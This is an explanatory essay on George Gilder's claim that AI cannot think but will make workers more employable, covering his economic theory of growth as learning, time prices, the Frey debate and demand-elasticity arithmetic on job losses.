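# George Gilder on AI, jobs and economic growth

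## Who is George Gilder, and what does he say about AI and work?

George Gilder (born 1939) is an American writer on economics and technology, an investor, and a co-founder of the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle. He holds that artificial intelligence cannot think, but that it will make the people who use it more productive and therefore easier to employ. He set out this view in a short book, *Gaming AI: Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs* (2020), and was still defending its main points in the summer of 2026.

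The outcome he rejects is technological unemployment, which is lasting joblessness caused by machines doing work that people used to do for pay. A typesetter who loses a job to a machine but soon finds another does not count. Much depends on whether employers use machines for augmentation or substitution. Augmentation increases what a worker can do, so the employer still needs the worker, as with an accountant and a spreadsheet. Substitution puts a machine in the worker's place, so the employer no longer needs the worker for that task, as when automatic lifts replaced lift operators. One machine can do both. Software that drafts contracts may augment the senior lawyer who checks the drafts and substitute for the junior who used to write them.

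### From supply-side economics to computing

Gilder made his name with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), which came out in the first months of Ronald Reagan's presidency and sold over a million copies. It brought supply-side economics to general readers. This is the view that growth comes mainly from producers, and so from low taxes, light regulation and freedom to start businesses. Jude Wanniski and Robert Bartley had developed it at the *Wall Street Journal* in the mid-1970s, in opposition to the Keynesian view that governments should steady the economy by managing total spending. Its best-known element is the Laffer curve, the idea that tax rates can rise so high that they bring in less revenue. Gilder added a moral argument. "Capitalism begins with giving," he wrote, meaning that entrepreneurs put in work and money before they know whether anyone wants what they make. Entrepreneurs have remained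 central to his economics, including his account of AI.

From the late 1980s he wrote mostly about computing and telecommunications. *Microcosm* (1989) dealt with the microchip and the physicist Carver Mead, and *Telecosm* (2000) with fibre optics. In *Life After Television* (1990) he predicted that computers linked by fibre-optic cable would make broadcast television obsolete, which looks fairly good now that so many people stream video. *The Silicon Eye* (2005) has held up less well. Its subtitle described a camera-chip company that aimed to make all current computers, cameras and mobile phones obsolete, but the company did not do so.

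Gilder combined his economics with his interest in computers in *Knowledge and Power* (2013), which sets out an information theory of economics in which wealth is knowledge and growth is learning. He restated the theory in *Life After Capitalism* (2023) with a slogan that Future of Capitalism used as the headline of its review: "Wealth is knowledge, growth is learning, information is surprise, money is time."

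Gilder made AI a main target in *Life After Google* (2018). Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for the economics site Econlib, summarised Gilder's complaint that Google's idea of intelligence relies too heavily on data, and that statistical analysis cannot create anything because it can only extend patterns from the past. Gilder predicted that the "Google system of the world" would be "swept away in our time", and that blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly, would help to replace it. That has not happened so far. David Gerard pointed out in a hostile review, *Creationism on the Blockchain*, that even an admirer of Gilder's in the conservative press found the case for blockchain badly made.

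The book also led him into the debate about work. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Gilder said it was fashionable in Silicon Valley to imagine a future in which most people retire to the beach on a guaranteed annual income. He called this future "delusional", and he calls the outlook behind it "Google Marxism". He told the broadcaster Mark Levin that Marx's great error was to see nineteenth-century railways and factories as the final human achievement in productivity, as Mind Matters reported in *George Gilder explains what's wrong with "Google Marxism"* (2018). Gilder thinks Google's leaders have made the same mistake about AI.

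Gilder's ties to the Discovery Institute bear on how to read him. He founded it with Bruce Chapman at the start of the 1990s, and it is best known for promoting intelligent design, the pseudoscientific claim that living things show the work of a designer. Gerard quotes a leaked strategy document in which the institute set out to reverse "the stifling dominance of the materialist worldview". Gilder calls the belief that the brain is a kind of computer the "materialist superstition", so his case against machine minds and the institute's case against evolution both oppose materialism. The institute's press published *Gaming AI*, and the institute is the parent organisation of Mind Matters, the news site that carries many of his remarks on AI. The site is a good record of what he said, but its praise for him is not independent. As of May 2025 he also directed the institute's Technology and Democracy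 Project, according to Mind Matters' *Philosopher George Gilder Talks About AI and Real Innovation*.

Gilder also has a commercial interest in technology. The author's note to his book review *Freedom and the Future* (Gilder, 2026), in the *Claremont Review of Books*, describes him as a venture capitalist and editor-in-chief of the *Gilder Technology Report*, his investment newsletter. Optimism about new technology is part of that business, and he sometimes makes forecasts about jobs alongside forecasts about products. In November 2025 he gave a keynote at COSM, a technology conference, in favour of wafer-scale chips, which are processors as large as a whole disc of silicon. He predicted that they would affect the world economy as much as the smartphone has, and pointed to the success of Cerebras, a company that makes them. In the conversation afterwards he said that AI would make people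 more employable, as Mind Matters reported in *George Gilder* (2025).

### *Gaming AI*

Gilder's *Gaming AI* (Discovery Institute Press, 2020) is only 56 pages long, and the institute offered it as a free download. *Artificial Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*, a 2021 review by Sofiia Kadykalo of Lviv Polytechnic National University in Ukraine, goes through the book in order.

Gilder begins at Bletchley Park in Britain, where Alan Turing and his colleagues built machines that broke German ciphers during the Second World War. He argues that this success made computer scientists confident that a machine could one day do everything a mind does. In 1965, Turing's associate I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention anyone needed to make.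 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that an electronic model of the chess champion Bobby Fischer's brain would play like Fischer.

Gilder's contemporary opponents include his friend Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known prophet of the singularity, the predicted point at which self-improving machines surpass human minds in everything. The historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines people with nothing left to do but pursue pleasure and eternal life. Elon Musk and the late physicist Stephen Hawking appear as people who worry that nobody knows how to control a machine mind. *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (Mind Matters, 2020) adds the physicist Max Tegmark to the list.

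Gilder's first objections are about hardware. Nearly every computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, so data has to wait to move between them, which engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. Adding machines also adds wiring, which becomes the constraint. The brain also uses far less energy. Gilder writes that a person who loses to a computer at the board game Go runs on twelve to fourteen watts, while the computer draws on data centres that consume gigawatts. The comparison is loose because those data centres serve many other users at the same time.

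Gilder then discusses copying a brain by mapping its connections. Biologists took ten years to map the nervous system of a roundworm one millimetre long, with about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections. Anthony Stretton, who had studied such worms for four decades, told Gilder that the map still did not explain how the worm's brain works. Gilder estimates that a human brain has about as many connections as the internet.

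The book's philosophical core is a distinction between maps and territories. In Go, the stones on the board are the whole game and stand for nothing else, so a program that searches positions fast enough will beat any human, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did. Outside games, a symbol is never the thing it stands for. Gilder takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce the point that a sign means something only to an interpreter, and he holds that a computer, however large, contains signs but no interpreter. *Why AI Geniuses Haven't Created True Thinking Machines* (Mind Matters, 2020) describes how he extends this argument to quantum computing, which he thinks still needs an observer outside the system, and to human creativity, which he thinks no algorithm can produce.

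In the closing pages, Gilder lists six assumptions that he attributes to believers in the singularity and tests them against self-driving cars, which have to cope with fog, ice and animals that aren't on any map. He concludes that the human brain remains the best analog computer and that "AI poses no threat to it whatsoever."

The book has "jobs" in its subtitle but seems to contain very little about them. The publisher's description doesn't mention the subject, and neither does a detailed review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, or Mats Larsson's July 2021 review, *Gilder, George*, on the site Investing by the Books. The engineer Robert J. Marks interviewed Gilder about the book, and Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* (2020) includes the programme notes. These list topics from the "demotion" of the human race to protein folding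 and wartime code-breaking, but not employment. Kadykalo is a partial exception. According to her abstract, Gilder expects people to direct AI in routine and mechanical work, and expects AI to help with creative work and even create new creative occupations. But her account of the chapters mentions the workplace only once, in a remark about the debate over machines replacing people. Gilder's case about employment is instead found in his interviews and his older work on economics.

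These reviewers liked the book, with reservations. Larsson called it an important contribution and left open whether Gilder was right. The Independent Institute's reviewer found the arguments generally sound but rushed. For instance, Gilder cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on creativity to show that computers cannot be creative as people are, but doesn't explain why that follows. The same reviewer noted that the book's argument depends on whether human minds are the product of material forces alone. If they are, a machine with general intelligence is possible in principle, however far off it may be. Objections about wiring and power use cannot settle whether such a machine is possible, because an optimist can reply that engineers will solve those problems in time.

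### His position in three claims

Gilder says AI cannot think, by which he means that a machine does not understand what its symbols refer to and cannot originate anything truly new. He does not deny that machines perform well, and the publisher's description of *Gaming AI* lists their victories in chess, Go, protein folding and securities trading. In 2023 he told Vish Gain, a journalist at the technology news site Silicon Republic, that ChatGPT was "a consensus engine" whose knowledge is plausible on the surface.

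Gilder says AI will make workers more productive. "It doesn't usurp human beings. It enhances us," he said at COSM in 2025. He also welcomes machines replacing a good deal of human labor, and told Gain that most people would be glad to hand manual work to a robot.

Gilder expects AI to disrupt work but not to cause mass unemployment. He believes that employers hire people for being productive and that technology makes them more productive, so people will find other things to do.

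The first claim is not enough to support the third. A machine can take over a task without understanding it, and an employer deciding whether to keep a bookkeeper is unlikely to consider whether the software has a mind.

His main statements since 2018 show a steady view of machine minds. The explicit promise about jobs comes to the fore after the release of ChatGPT:

- **September 2018:** "Machines can't be minds," he says in a *Wall Street Journal* interview reported by the Catholic University of America (2018).
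- **October 2018:** He accuses Google of "Marxism" in his conversation with Levin.
- **April 2019:** He calls Google's vision of AI "usurping human minds" an "eschaton", a belief about the end of history, in remarks that Mind Matters later reprinted.
- **October 2020:** *Gaming AI* appears, with its verdict that AI is no threat to the human brain.
- **September 2021:** He discusses the book in the Independent Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Think but It Can Transform the Economy* (2021).
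- **Early 2023:** "The more technology, the more jobs," he tells Gain at a Huawei event in Barcelona.
- **November 2025:** AI will make people "more productive and thus more employable", he says at COSM, as Mind Matters reported.
- **Summer 2026:** AI "does not obviate human intellect but depends on it", Gilder writes in a review of the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's *How Progress Ends*.

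## How does he think economies grow, and what would AI change?

Gilder thinks that economies grow because people learn, and that the most important learning comes from entrepreneurs who try things nobody could have predicted. He presents this information theory in *Knowledge and Power* (2013) and *Life After Capitalism* (2023). He sees AI as a tool that helps people learn faster.

### Wealth as knowledge

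Gilder argues that an economy can't become richer by having more matter, because the amount of matter in the world does not change. In *The Need for a New Economics*, which Financial Sense published as a summary of his 2013 book, he cites the economist Thomas Sowell's point that a Neanderthal in his cave had all the natural resources people have today but lacked the knowledge to use them. Gilder concludes that knowledge is itself wealth, not just a source of it. His main historical evidence is the recovery of Germany and Japan after the Second World War, which he says had destroyed nearly all of their factories and equipment. The example depends on that claim, because any factories that survived would also have helped the recovery. It also doesn't show whose know-how mattered, and Gilder credits entrepreneurs where others might credit engineers or schools.

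Gilder equates wealth with knowledge, so he sees growth as learning. He treats each new business as an experiment, in which an entrepreneur guesses what people will want, spends money on the guess and finds out whether it was right. In his account, the interest rate represents the return that investors expect on average, and profit or loss is the part they did not expect. One of his examples is Qualcomm, a wireless company that claimed to have a way around the shortage of radio bandwidth. Critics more or less called its executives charlatans, but its technology won, as The American Spectator's *Knowing All The Way* recounts. Gilder also thinks that a firm creates no wealth if the government guarantees it against bankruptcy, because nobody learns whether its idea was any good.

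The slogan "information is surprise" comes from Claude Shannon, who in 1948 worked out how to measure the capacity of a communications channel. He measured the information in a message by how improbable the message was, so that a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, a message that had one chance in 1,024 carries ten, and a message that was certain to arrive carries none. Entropy is the average over all the messages the sender might choose, and Gilder reads it as a measure of the sender's freedom. In *Surprise and Creativity*, an essay he wrote for the Washington Examiner when *Knowledge and Power* came out, he connects it with a remark by the economist Albert Hirschman: "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us." Gilder says central planning would work if creativity didn't come as a surprise.

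Gilder wants some things to be predictable. A radio receiver can pick out a message because the wave that carries it is regular. Gilder says that businesses need regular carriers too, such as property rights, the rule of law, stable money and modest, predictable taxes. When the value of money swings, for instance, an entrepreneur can't easily tell whether a loss came from a bad product or from the currency.

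Shannon's measure suits Gilder's theory poorly because it concerns how probable a message is, not how valuable. A page of random letters carries more Shannon information than a page of English of the same length, and a product's failure can be as surprising as its success. Gilder knows that surprises can be bad. Morris's review of *Knowledge and Power*, which has the same title as the book, quotes his remark that "Entropy is Janus-faced", with good surprises on one side and noise on the other. Gilder's best reply is that entrepreneurs produce the surprises, and profit and loss then show which ones are worth having. That is reasonable, but it means that the theory relies on profit to identify valuable surprises and makes very little use of Shannon's mathematics. Nobody in 1980 could have calculated the probability of the smartphone, so its information can't be measured in bits. Profit is also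 an imperfect measure of value, because firms can earn it from monopolies and subsidies.

Gilder also uses mathematical logic to connect his economics with his view that machines cannot think. He argues that Kurt Gödel showed that every logical system depends on axioms it cannot prove, and that Alan Turing showed that computers need an "oracle" from outside. "In a computer, they are programmers. In an economy, they are entrepreneurs," he writes. David Gordon, in The Misesian's *Confusion Worse Confounded*, objects to a similar use of Gödel in *Life After Capitalism*. Gödel's theorem concerns arithmetic, not all logical systems, and Gödel himself proved that one important part of logic is complete. Turing's oracle doesn't support Gilder's comparison much either, because it was an imaginary device for answering questions that no program can answer, and programmers can't generally answer them.

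### What happened to incentives?

In 2013 Gilder wrote, "The economy is not chiefly an incentive system. It is an information system." This is a change from the supply-side case of *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), in which lower tax rates encourage people to work and invest. Looking back in the Washington Examiner essay, he says the book had two incompatible characters, an "optimizing homunculus" who responds to prices and a visionary who creates new things. The neoconservative editor Irving Kristol had asked for a theory that could both justify capitalism morally and explain growth. Kristol praised the book but did not accept that Gilder could attach altruism to classical economics. The information theory was Gilder's second attempt at such a theory, and it put the visionary at the centre.

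His policies barely changed. According to The American Spectator's *George Gilder on the Materialist Superstition*, he was explaining the shift in 2012 by saying that high tax rates do harm because they impede the flow of information, much as needless stop signs slow traffic. He also thought that focusing on incentives made capitalism look like greed, which he said mostly leads businesspeople to ask the government for guarantees. But drivers stop at stop signs because of what will happen if they don't. A tax likewise reduces the number of business experiments mainly by changing what people expect to gain from them, so his explanation still depends on incentives.

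Some of Gilder's new theory was already in his old one. In 1981 he said that under capitalism "the returns are not predetermined", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A visit with a neocapitalist prophet*. Richard Salsman of Duke University, who reviewed *Life After Capitalism* for the Independent Institute, was annoyed that Gilder now made fun of supply-siders, and called his four main propositions "paltry platitudes". Salsman pointed out that economists from Jean-Baptiste Say to Paul Romer had already explained wealth by enterprise and ideas. Salsman seems right that the theory is less new than Gilder says, though that doesn't make it false.

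### Learning curves and time prices

The learning curve is a familiar case of growth as learning. It is the regular fall in unit cost as the total quantity ever produced rises. In many industries, the cost falls by about the same percentage each time that total doubles. If the percentage is 20% and a device costs $100 to make when the factory has made 1,000 of them, it will cost $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and $51.20 at 8,000. The cost falls because workers become quicker, engineers remove steps and less material goes to waste.

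The learning curve fits Gilder's claim that growth is learning better than his claim that information is surprise, because a firm can forecast the curve and plan around it. He could answer that only the overall rate of improvement is regular, and that the particular improvements still surprise the people who find them.

To compare gains across different goods, Gilder needs a common unit, and he uses time. He writes that "learning is measured by time saved". The time price of a good is its money price divided by hourly income, which gives the hours of work needed to buy it. For example, suppose a good costs $10 when the wage is $20 an hour:

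- **At first:** $10 ÷ $20 = 0.5 hours.
- **Later, at a price of $12 and a wage of $40:** $12 ÷ $40 = 0.3 hours.

The money price rose by 20%, but the time price fell by 40%. An hour of work now buys about 1.67 times as much (0.5 ÷ 0.3). Time prices need no adjustment for inflation because the price and the wage are both in the money of the day.

Gilder credits the idea to the economist William Nordhaus, who studied the history of lighting. According to Gilder's foreword to the book *Superabundance*, whose figures are reproduced in the blog post *Time Prices*, an average worker around 1800 had to work almost 1,000 hours to buy candles that gave as much light as about 10 minutes' work bought in 1990. Time prices can also understate progress when tools improve. Gale Pooley, who wrote two chapters of *Life After Capitalism*, calculated that the work needed to buy one hammer in 1902 now buys 18.1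 of them. But Future of Capitalism noted that builders now use nail guns, so the cost of driving a nail has fallen even further.

### What *Superabundance* found

Gilder relies heavily on *Superabundance* (2022), by Marian Tupy and Pooley, who say they built their method on his propositions. They calculated the "time prices" of 50 basic commodities, covering energy, food, raw materials and metals, by dividing each price by hourly income. The book's introduction reports that the average time price fell by 71.6% between 1980 and 2018, while the world's population grew by 71.2%. The work that bought one basket of commodities in 1980 bought about 3.5 baskets in 2018.

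Even zinc, whose time price fell least, became 22% cheaper, Robert Whaples noted in his review for the Independent Institute. Tupy and Pooley use "superabundance" to mean that the amount an hour's work buys grows faster than the population. In Superabundance's *The Tupy-Pooley Framework*, they report finding it in all 18 datasets they examined.

The *Simon Abundance Index* (2026), Human Progress' update of the commodity series, puts the fall from 1980 to 2025 at 70.9%. An hour's work therefore bought only about 3.4 baskets in 2025, roughly the same as in 2018. Human Progress attributes the setbacks in between to the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and says the index has been recovering since 2023.

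For the world as a whole, Tupy and Pooley measured income as GDP per hour worked, as they explained in Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021). GDP includes profits and rents as well as pay. Suppose the $40 in the example above is output per hour, while the worker's pay has risen only from $20 to $25. That worker must then work 0.48 hours to buy the good, so its time price has fallen by 4% instead of 40%.

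Tupy and Pooley answer this fairly well, because they also used American pay. The time price of a basket of five metals fell by 89.2% for blue-collar workers and 82.6% for unskilled workers between 1900 and 2018. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl adds in *“Superabundance” Review* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) that American median, average and unskilled wages have followed much the same trend since 1973.

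Horpedahl's own complaint is that Tupy and Pooley's book says too little about services, which make up about two-thirds of American consumer spending. It has about one page on housing and nothing on the cost of college, and its only health care examples are cosmetic procedures. Tupy and Pooley reply that hospital bills would be lower if hospitals faced as much competition as cosmetic surgeons do. Horpedahl thinks they may be right but that nobody can know for sure, since people shop for cosmetic surgery differently than they do for heart surgery.

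Gilder is less careful than Tupy and Pooley here. He says in his foreword that workers could buy 252% more "goods and services" in 2018 than in 1980, but that figure covers only the 50 commodities (3.52 baskets instead of one), not services such as haircuts, rental housing or doctors' visits.

### The disagreement with Frey

Gilder most recently set out the theory in his summer 2026 review of *How Progress Ends*, by Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute. Frey argues that the world is heading for a "productivity plateau". He thinks centralised bureaucracies can help a country catch up because they are good at spreading existing technology, but a country that has reached the frontier needs decentralised experiments to invent more. The people who did well under the old arrangement tend to block the new one, and it has often taken a war to remove them.

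China is one of Frey's main cases. After 1993, the government cut 43% of the jobs in state-owned enterprises, about 33 million. Urban private employment rose from 11 million to 79 million between 1992 and 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the Communist Party has tightened its control over business again. Frey thinks the United States has meanwhile become more bureaucratic and protectionist. If he is right, trying new things is getting harder in both of the world's largest economies.

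Gilder admires much of this history but thinks Frey trusts official statistics too much. He dismisses early Soviet and Chinese growth figures as mostly "party claims and figments". He notes that free products such as Wikipedia do not appear in national income, and he says time prices show much faster progress than Frey's numbers do. He writes that "growth derives from learning", and he thinks learning depends on a few exceptionally talented people who are free to act and to become richer than everyone else. He therefore has little patience with Frey's hope that a strong bureaucracy and an entrepreneurial class could share power.

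Gilder is right that GDP misses free products, but a basket of 50 commodities misses them too. Time prices avoid arguments about inflation adjustment, but the worldwide figures still depend on official statistics because they use GDP per hour. Gilder himself has called GDP growth "fraudulent" when it consists mostly of government spending. More importantly, time prices measure past progress, while Frey is asking whether progress will continue at the same pace. Two centuries of falling time prices could still end in a plateau. Gilder may also be right that a few talented people make most of the discoveries, but he gives no evidence about how unequal incomes must be for them to do it.

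The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Frey quotes on how briefly most societies stay inventive, partly supports each view. In a November 2026 interview on Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, he says there is no evidence that people will ever run out of ideas, though his colleague Robert Gordon thinks they eventually will. Mokyr worries instead about institutions, including whether people remain free to challenge accepted beliefs. Gilder agrees that freedom matters, and he ends his review by accepting that a plateau could come without it. Gilder and Frey disagree more about how to measure progress and what government can do for it than about whether it can stop.

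### What he expects from computing

In Gilder's theory, machines have a supporting role. "A surprise in a machine is a breakdown," he said in a 2018 interview quoted by Econlib, so the useful surprises have to come from people. But in November 2025 he said that AI would "produce all sorts of surprising outcomes". The two remarks are compatible if he means that people using AI will surprise us. However, he judges an idea by whether it makes a profit, and we can't tell from the profit whether a person or a machine thought of it.

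AI might also raise growth without being creative in Gilder's sense. Mokyr says that a lot of innovation recombines existing ideas, and that better access to knowledge makes this easier.

In 2023, Gilder called AI "a tremendous advance" but "probably smaller than the discovery of the microchip", according to DonorsTrust's *Giving Ventures Podcast*. He was more excited about graphene, a form of carbon that he expected to have an impact like that of silicon in the 1980s.

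By late 2025 his enthusiasm had moved to the wafer-scale processors that he promoted at COSM. Gilder (2025) explains why in *The Microchip Era Is About to End*. The machines that print chips by projecting light onto silicon can't print one much larger than about 800 square millimetres, so a big AI system has to divide its calculations among thousands of chips and combine the results, which takes a lot of wiring and communication. A wafer-scale processor keeps much more of the work, and the memory, on one piece of silicon. Cerebras's WSE-3 has about four trillion transistors, while Nvidia's largest chips have up to 208 billion.

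Gilder writes that Cerebras has reduced a data centre to "a small box" by stacking sixteen of these wafers, with 64 trillion transistors in total. That is roughly as many transistors as 300 of Nvidia's largest chips have. Colossus 2, the data centre he uses as his example of the old approach, has an estimated one million Nvidia chips. Transistor counts are a crude guide to performance, but the box looks like it could replace a small data centre, not one of the largest.

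Gilder predicts that wafer-scale computing will affect the world economy as much as the smartphone has, but this is hard to check because he said only that it would happen "eventually". Mind Matters reported that when his interviewer at the COSM conference asked about the next five to ten years, he answered "Superabundance". That prediction is easier to test because it implies that time prices will keep falling.

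However, falling time prices would not show that AI had left people with work. A time price is a good's price divided by an hourly wage, and someone without a job has no hourly wage to count. A time price based on the average wage can even fall because people lose their jobs. Suppose one worker earns $10 an hour and another earns $30, so that the average is $20 and a $15 good costs 0.75 hours. If the lower-paid worker loses their job, the average wage among the employed rises to $30 and the time price falls to 0.5 hours, although nobody got a raise. The New York Times reported that Pooley answered a question about inequality by saying that rich and poor people have the same 24 hours in a day, but an unemployed person can't find anyone to pay for those hours.

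Gilder's best reply is that Tupy and Pooley designed time prices to measure abundance, not employment. Cheaper goods also help people who live on pensions, savings or a relative's earnings. That is true, but someone still has to earn the money, so his optimism about work depends on a separate argument that higher productivity creates jobs.

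## Why does he expect AI to create work rather than end it?

Gilder made his fullest case about jobs in his 2023 interview with Gain, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He doesn't set it out step by step, but his remarks there and the argument of *Gaming AI* fit together as five premises:

1. Employers hire people because they are productive.
2. Technology makes people more productive.
3. There is no fixed number of jobs, so a machine that does more does not leave people with less to do.
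4. AI recombines what people have already done and cannot create anything new.
5. AI will therefore take over the routine functions of a job and leave the decisions to people.

He concludes that AI will make people more employable. His first three premises apply to any machine, including looms and tractors, so he needs the last two to show that AI is no exception.

The third premise is right, and economists call the opposite belief the lump of labour fallacy. But the premise shows only that employment can grow, not that it will. The first premise is incomplete, because a productive worker can still lose a job to a machine that does the same work for less. The second doesn't distinguish the workers technology helps from those it replaces. "Technology enhances human beings and thus makes us more employable," Gilder told Gain, but a spreadsheet can help an accountant while putting her clerk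 out of work.

### Which work would go to machines?

Gilder is happy for robots to take over manual work and relaxed about the upheaval, which he told Gain makes life "interesting and provocative". However, in his 2026 review of Frey's book, he repeats the roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox that hiking is very hard for robots, while grandmaster chess is easier for computers. If that pattern holds, AI will take over office work before manual work.

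Gilder thinks AI can perform the function of office and professional jobs such as banking and teaching, but he says it can't and shouldn't replace the decisions that reflect a creative human mind. He told Gain that the real danger is that "people worship it and defer to it", because they come to believe that their own perception no longer matters.

This worry weakens Gilder's fifth premise, because people can hand a decision to AI even if he is right that AI is bad at making it. A bank that lets software approve loans no longer needs a loan officer to do it. So the claim that decisions will stay with people is partly advice about how to use AI.

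### Why he thinks AI cannot create

Gilder bases the fourth premise on Shannon's idea that information is surprise. A machine's program and inputs determine what it does, so he thinks it can't add anything surprising. He told Levin in the interview that Mind Matters (2018) excerpted that machines are "deterministic almost by definition". In the Hoover Institution interview of the same year, he said AI developers imitate creativity by adding randomness, which he called "minus information".

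But an outcome can be fixed in advance and still surprise everyone. The product of two very large numbers has only one possible value, yet nobody knows it until someone multiplies them. A chess program can follow its code exactly and beat its programmer with a move the programmer never considered. A person who can't predict a program's output gains information from it in Shannon's sense, and randomness increases that information. Gilder would have a better argument if he said that machines can't produce *valuable* surprises, but that claim doesn't follow from Shannon's theory.

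He does offer some evidence about AI's ability. His 2026 review cites a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. According to Gilder, language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed near zero, and OpenAI's GPT-4 reached only about 5%. Those scores were about two years old when he published the review.

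*Gaming AI* takes a different approach and attacks the six assumptions behind belief in the singularity, which Kadykalo reproduces from page 50:

- Modelling: a computer can model a brain deterministically.
- Big data: a bigger dataset is always better, with no diminishing returns.
- Binary reality: there are reliable links between maps and territories, and between symbols and their objects.
- Ergodicity: the same inputs always produce the same outputs in the world.
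- Locality: people's actions reflect only the physical forces that act on them directly.
- Digital time: time is objective and comes in discrete steps.

Some of these are doubtful, but AI can do a great deal of paid work without them. A program that drafts letters doesn't need to model a brain, and a program that forecasts sales can work with probabilities, so it doesn't need the same inputs to produce the same outputs every time. (Ergodicity normally means something else, roughly that averages over a long time match averages across all possible states.)

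The assumption about binary reality matters most for jobs. Mind Matters explains it as the belief that reality will somehow signal to the computer when its map is out of date. If that belief is false, employers may need people to notice when things have changed. But they can also change the workplace to suit the machine. In an example from *Gaming AI* included in Kadykalo's review, Chinese developers of self-driving cars have tried to adapt the roads to the cars, in effect building a "virtual railroad". A company can do something similar by making every customer fill in the same online form, which software can then process without a clerk.

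Gilder told the Hoover Institution that a machine exceeds the human mind only in certain functions, as an abacus or a calculator does. The comparison only weakly supports his view on employment, because "computer" used to be a job title for people who did arithmetic for a living, and machines ended that occupation.

### "Google Marxism"

Gilder's 2018 charge of "Google Marxism" was also an argument about work. He says Marx and Silicon Valley both supposed that technology had solved the problem of production for good, which would leave only the challenge of how to distribute wealth. According to Mind Matters, he repeated the comparison at a 2019 panel in Dallas called "Will 'Smart' Machines Take Over Our Jobs?"

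The charge works against anyone who thinks there is nothing left to invent. If entrepreneurs will keep inventing products that nobody can yet imagine, nobody can list all the jobs of the future and show that machines will do them. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of mass unemployment.

But Gilder's opponents don't generally believe that invention is over. Kurzweil expects machines to design better machines, which would mean much more invention, with people playing a smaller part in it. To answer him, Gilder has to show that the new products will need human labour, and the comparison with Marx doesn't show that.

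### What happens when one worker can do the work of ten?

In June 2019, Gilder joined Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, for a public discussion in Shenzhen. Ren said that AI augments human abilities rather than replacing them, according to the transcript in Huawei's *In His Own Words* (2019). He also said that a few people might one day solve problems that now require many people. Gilder replied that he didn't think any other corporate leader could give such a sophisticated analysis.

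Ren's two statements are compatible, because AI could augment the few workers who stay while their employer no longer needs the rest. How many stay depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which economists measure with the price elasticity of demand, *e*.

Suppose an industry has 100 workers, output per worker rises tenfold and the price falls to a tenth. If *e* is constant, customers buy 10^*e* times as much. Each worker makes ten times as much, so the number of workers is multiplied by 10^*e* ÷ 10, or 10^(*e*−1).

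| Elasticity (*e*) | Quantity bought | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 316 |

Gilder's slogan "the more technology, the more jobs" is therefore true of an industry if *e* is above 1 and false if it is below 1. Food is the classic case of low elasticity. People don't eat ten times as much when it gets cheaper, so mechanised farms need far fewer workers. Film effects may have high elasticity. More people make them now than before computer-generated imagery, according to *The End of Work?* (2026), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

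The calculation also assumes that companies pass on all their savings to customers. Suppose output per worker rises tenfold but the price only halves, because there is little competition or because the AI is expensive. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers would buy only 2.8 times as much, and the industry would need 28 workers.

### Where would the other workers go?

Job losses in one industry need not mean fewer jobs overall. Suppose customers spend $10 million a year on the industry's product, which pays 100 workers $100,000 each. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend only about $3.2 million after the price falls, enough to pay 32 workers. If they spend the $6.8 million they save on goods and services that need just as much labour per dollar, that money can pay the other 68.

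The same reasoning applies when demand is elastic. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend $31.6 million on the product. If they cover the extra $21.6 million by cutting back on other purchases, other industries will lose workers. So the 216 new jobs in this industry are not all new jobs for the economy.

The 68 workers can find new jobs only if customers spend the money they save and the businesses that receive it need people rather than more machines. The workers also need suitable skills, or time to learn them, and may have to move.

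Ren gave a favourable example in Shenzhen. Huawei had closed a software business with up to 20,000 employees and moved them into its more important businesses, and he credited them with much of the growth in its consumer and cloud divisions. Gilder discusses a much larger case in his review of Frey's book. When Chinese state enterprises laid off workers, Premier Zhu Rongji told them to find private jobs, and Gilder writes that most did. In both cases, though, the workers lost their posts through reorganisation rather than automation, and growing businesses still needed human labour.

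The Industrial Revolution is a less happy example. The labour economist David Autor, in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), argues that the Luddites, the British textile workers who protested against mechanisation, had good reason to be afraid. Factories quickly wiped out the handloom weavers after 1815, and working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. Gilder's prediction could come true in the long run and still do little to help someone who loses a job at fifty.

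### Hinton's objection

Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, expects a much worse outcome. In a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that massive unemployment seems very likely to many people, as Fore reported in *'Godfather of AI' says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (2025). Hinton pointed to the roughly one trillion dollars that technology companies are investing in data centres and chips. He thinks they expect to earn much of it back by selling AI that does workers' jobs more cheaply. He agrees that AI will create new jobs, but thinks it will eliminate far more.

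The argument for treating AI differently from earlier machines is that those machines left people other jobs to move to. When tractors replaced farm workers, people could take factory jobs, and when robots entered factories, they could take office jobs. But if AI can substitute for thought in general, it may be able to do the new job too. For example, a displaced accountant could retrain as a software tester and find that AI already tests the software.

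The elasticity example shows why this could happen suddenly. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in an industry, so that each worker produces ten times as much. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises from 100 to 316. If AI does 99% and the price falls to a hundredth, employment rises to 1,000. If AI does 100%, employment falls to zero. Strong demand protects jobs only while each unit of output needs some human work, so we can't infer from rising employment at 90% what will happen at 100%.

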